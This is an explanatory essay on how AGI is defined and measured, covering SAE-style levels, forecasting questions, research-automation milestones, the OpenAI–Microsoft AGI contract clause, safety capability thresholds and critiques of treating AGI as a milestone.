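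In 2020, Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe made the broader complaint that the numbering encouraged people to imagine steady progress toward a self-sufficient car and to overlook the roads, rules and human workers that real systems depend on. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed categories based on what the person in the car must do, such as supervising the car or simply riding in it.

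The SAE levels are also a poor guide to safety. Automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment, yet the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety credits it with preventing about half of rear-end crashes. In 2024 the institute reported little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. A buyer who chose a car by its SAE level could pay extra for convenience and miss the feature more likely to prevent a crash.

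The levels of driving automation have still been useful to regulators. Since 2021, American authorities have required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or higher. The order could be short because manufacturers already knew what those terms meant. The levels work best for specifying whether the person or the system is driving.

### Questions that someone can resolve

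A forecast is only worth scoring if people can later agree on whether it came true. "Will there be a Competent AGI by 2030?" fails this test because DeepMind has not fixed the list of tasks or the share of them that a system must pass, so forecasters have had to write their own definitions. The table compares two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, with one from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record.

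| Question | What must happen | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test, a test of what pronouns refer to and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, answers questions in many subjects, solves programming problems and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
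| FRI | AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Metaculus medians are from July 2026 and the FRI survey is from April and May. Forecasts for the easiest and hardest definitions differ by more than 20 years, although all three definitions are supposed to describe general AI.

The Metaculus questions contain exact pass marks. To count as weakly general AI, a system must reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. To count as general AI, it must answer at least 75 percent of questions correctly in every subject of a large knowledge test and at least 90 percent on average.

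These pass marks make the questions easier to settle but tie them to particular tests. A question with four requirements resolves only when a system has met all four, so the forecast for general AI may mostly reflect when people expect robots to be able to build a model car. DeepMind would not require that task. The Turing test in the easier question follows the rules of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. The question could stay open for years after a capable system exists because nobody has organized the right test.

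FRI's definition comes closer to what many people mean by AGI. It resembles DeepMind's Expert level but requires "every" occupation rather than "most" tasks, so a single occupation that AI cannot yet do could delay AGI by decades. The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without this condition, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is later than 2050, because the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). This calculation is rough because it combines medians from many people's forecasts.

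Different people answered the Metaculus and FRI questions, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a better comparison, and it suggests that even an exact definition doesn't guarantee a consistent forecast. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites the survey's median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for the full automation of labor was 2116. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year difference seems to come from how the question was asked.

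### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, uses milestones in AI research instead of levels of general ability. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, companies reach them in this order:

- A superhuman coder does all the programming that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
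- A superhuman AI researcher also does the rest of the research, including choosing which experiments to run.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at this work than the best human.
- An artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The scenario placed all four systems between March and December 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts, but it still puts the systems in this order because each would help to build the next. It therefore estimates how much each one would speed up research. If AI multiplies the pace by five, researchers make five months of progress in one month.

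The order is therefore a claim about causes. The levels of AGI include no such claim, so reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults doesn't imply that the 90th will follow soon. But the causal claim could be wrong. If research is limited mainly by computing power for experiments, engineers who work 30 times as fast will spend much of their time waiting for results, and the second milestone could arrive long after the first.

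A system can also reach one of these milestones without being generally capable. A superhuman coder might be poor at law, medicine and conversation, and DeepMind's scheme would then still class it as an Emerging AGI. Anyone who waited for Competent AGI before preparing for rapid progress could therefore miss the arrival of the coder that started it.

### Counting work at each level

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, applies levels to work rather than to a model. The company rates how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work under human supervision as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

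This share, unlike an average level, would stay the same if Anthropic renumbered its levels, but it depends on how the company counts work. If Claude leads 26 one-hour tasks and people lead 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks but only about 3 percent of the hours.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model may overrate work that resembles its own, and people who read only its summaries of a project could make the same mistake. Independent raters could check a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. The increase since February is meaningful only if the standard for "leading" stayed the same. The easiest way to ensure that would be to have one unchanged model rate the work from both months.

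The index is easier to act on than an overall level because it concerns one activity. A manager can look at the tasks that Claude now leads and ask who reviews them. The figure doesn't mean that 26 percent of Anthropic's research needs no people, or that a quarter of its researchers are no longer needed.

### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft gave AGI legal consequences long before anyone had agreed on how to recognize it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through OpenAI's later statements.

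According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when a system met its charter's economic definition of AGI, and Microsoft's licenses would not cover that system. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to its future technology by declaring AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, but the charter didn't specify which work counted or how to test a system's performance on it.

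The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a report by the news site The Information that a later agreement added a condition to the definition, requiring the systems to generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they are a poor measure of it. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a mediocre chatbot, while a system that matched people at everything might earn nothing if its developer judged it too dangerous to sell. The wording Willison quotes refers to systems with the "ability to generate" the profits, so the companies could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had to earn the money first.

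In October 2025, the companies added the panel of independent experts as an outside check. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, the panel's verdict would have affected only some of Microsoft's rights.

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | At AGI |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
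| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, even if AGI came earlier |

The panel reduced OpenAI's power to judge its own systems, but the announcement didn't name the experts or give the definition they would use. The companies also limited how much could depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products after AGI, and its access to research methods would end by a fixed date even if the panel never found that AGI had arrived.

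The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced a rewritten agreement. Under it, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI.

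Willison concludes that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Aguilera Briones is more cautious because the public documents don't specify whether the panel still has a role. The documents also give no reason for the change, but The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies began to renegotiate because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. The clause may therefore have ended for commercial reasons, not because the companies decided that AGI was impossible to define.

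When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, declaring AGI no longer affected the revenue-share payments between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a report quoted by Siegler, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Its tasks are shorter than real jobs, so a high score would not have met the charter's definition, but it would have been more relevant than a score on puzzle games. If the revenue share had still depended on the declaration, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to ask for a GDPval score.

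### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies have found thresholds for a single dangerous ability more useful in practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and applies them separately to areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at Critical could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

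OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, the company trained it to refuse advanced hacking tasks and planned to give less restricted access only to trusted people who defend computer systems. Whether Astra was an AGI made no difference to these precautions. They would be needed for a system that could only hack, but not for one that excelled at writing novels and accounting but couldn't write code.

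Safety thresholds also need a different standard of proof from contracts. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost a company $1 million, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cost society $50 million. The safeguards are worthwhile if the model has more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 percent, of being dangerous. A panel deciding whether Microsoft should lose its exclusive rights would presumably require at least a better-than-even chance that AGI had been achieved. One definition of AGI could hardly serve both purposes, because the company should act on much weaker evidence than the panel.

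With tiers of this kind, as with OpenAI's five stages, the company rates itself, which is a weakness. Aguilera Briones compares how OpenAI and Anthropic govern their safety thresholds. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of policy changes, and says it wants independent review, but it also decides for itself when a model has crossed a threshold. The people whom a dangerous model could harm have no formal say in either process.

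Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a proposal on November 30 for superintelligence thresholds that all leading developers would share. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before its AI passed each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and where the first was set would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies would fall behind without shared thresholds, and say that OpenAI's pause in training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

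DeepMind's levels would not help with such limits, because every system that outperforms all humans is at Level 5. OpenAI instead suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity can distinguish between models far above human ability, but it doesn't show what they can do. For example, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, even though the model, and therefore its perplexity on a given text, was the same.

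The proposal also has no number for the first limit, nobody to check that developers obey it and no penalty if they don't. The same gaps made the AGI clause hard to apply.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones assessed whether definitions of AGI are good enough for public decisions. He scored each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. He described a sixth criterion, governance, in writing instead of scoring it. Governance covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

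| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
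| Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The Levels of AGI do well on breadth and autonomy, which they address explicitly. They get only partial marks on the other criteria because they lack a benchmark, an exact comparison group and a fixed procedure for revisions. Aguilera Briones notes under governance that DeepMind, a leading AI company, wrote the levels and that there is no outside certifier or appeal. He doesn't treat this as evidence that DeepMind's ratings are biased.

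He gives no total score because it would hide these differences. The profiles still show that the Levels of AGI score at least as high as OpenAI's charter on every criterion. They can't be ranked overall against the ten domains, which score higher on testability and comparison but lower on autonomy.

Aguilera Briones's high mark for breadth is questionable under his own rules. They require a structure of domains that nobody can change after seeing how a system performs, and give a partial mark if the tasks can still be changed when someone applies the definition. Morris and colleagues fixed the idea of generality in advance but left the tasks open, so a partial mark seems to fit the rules better. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he chose the examples, designed the scoring and did it alone, and nobody else has yet applied the criteria to the same definitions, so his results reflect one reader's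 careful judgement.

Aguilera Briones's most useful point is that a definition can suit one purpose but not another. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness. Forecasters need a definition that tracks a measurable trend, and a safety threshold should trigger early, even at the risk of false alarms. He scored the definitions for a fourth purpose, deciding whether a system has officially reached AGI, and expects the other purposes to need different weights.

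### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this last purpose is a mistake. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will cause sudden effects when AI crosses it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test had clearly worked and whose military importance was immediate. An announcement of AGI would not help a business decide what to buy, a government what to regulate or a safety team what to fix.

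Their main reason is that general-purpose technologies take a long time to spread. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. Productivity rose much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. If AI follows this pattern, its economic effects will depend less on when a capability appears than on how firms reorganize, what the law allows and whether people trust the results. Historians might be able to date AGI's arrival by its effects, but nobody could know that date early enough to act on it.

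The AI Futures Project's scenario challenges this view in the case of AI research. An AI company that has a superhuman researcher can put thousands of copies to work on its own research the same day, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. If those copies greatly speed up progress, crossing a threshold could have sudden effects. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can answer that research also has slow steps, such as running large experiments and learning from real use. The disagreement is partly about facts, and the pace of progress at companies that automate their research should help settle it.

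Slow adoption is also less reassuring about misuse. Companies may take years to reorganize around AI, but one group of hackers with the right model could do serious damage in a week. However, this is a reason to set thresholds for hacking ability rather than for AGI.

Morris and colleagues' case for levels survives much of this criticism because they wanted to replace the single AGI milestone. If one company claims "AGI" and another claims "human-level reasoning", a shared vocabulary can help a minister ask both whom they compared their system with, on which tasks, and how much a person still supervises it. The answers would be useful even if the minister never learned the system's overall level. But people can rely on the labels instead of asking these questions, as some drivers did when they took a higher SAE level to mean a safer car.

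A vocabulary can also give its authors influence over the people who adopt it. Aguilera Briones worries about countries that regulate AI with definitions written abroad. A government that measures its progress by a foreign index may spend scarce money on raising its score, whether or not the index reflects what its citizens need. He wants each country to be able to examine a shared scale, object to it and refuse a revision, but he doesn't want each to invent its own.

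### Do levels predict what happens?

Levels would be useful for forecasts and decisions if they predicted effects that people care about. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether DeepMind's levels, OpenAI's stages or the OECD's scales do so.

The most promising step is *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which expresses the difference between AI's ratings on the nine scales and an occupation's requirements as an AI Capability Gap. A small gap means AI is close to meeting the job's requirements. The smallest gaps are in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest are in jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding people and taking responsibility. The measure is meant to help people think about the next 5 to 10 years.

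These results are plausible, but they are not yet evidence that the scales predict anything. The OECD expects the actual effects to depend on adoption, regulation, changes within organizations and social choices. Calculating the gap by subtracting one level from another would also be a problem, because steps on the nine scales may differ in size.

Researchers could test the measure by recording every occupation's gap now, before anyone can adjust the scales to fit the outcome, and comparing it in a few years with how much of the work AI has taken over. They should also compare it with simpler predictors, such as how much of a job people do on a computer. If a simple predictor did just as well, the nine scales would add nothing to the forecast. If small gaps led to rapid change only where the law allowed it, the scales would still be informative, but mainly about what employers could do rather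 than what they would do.
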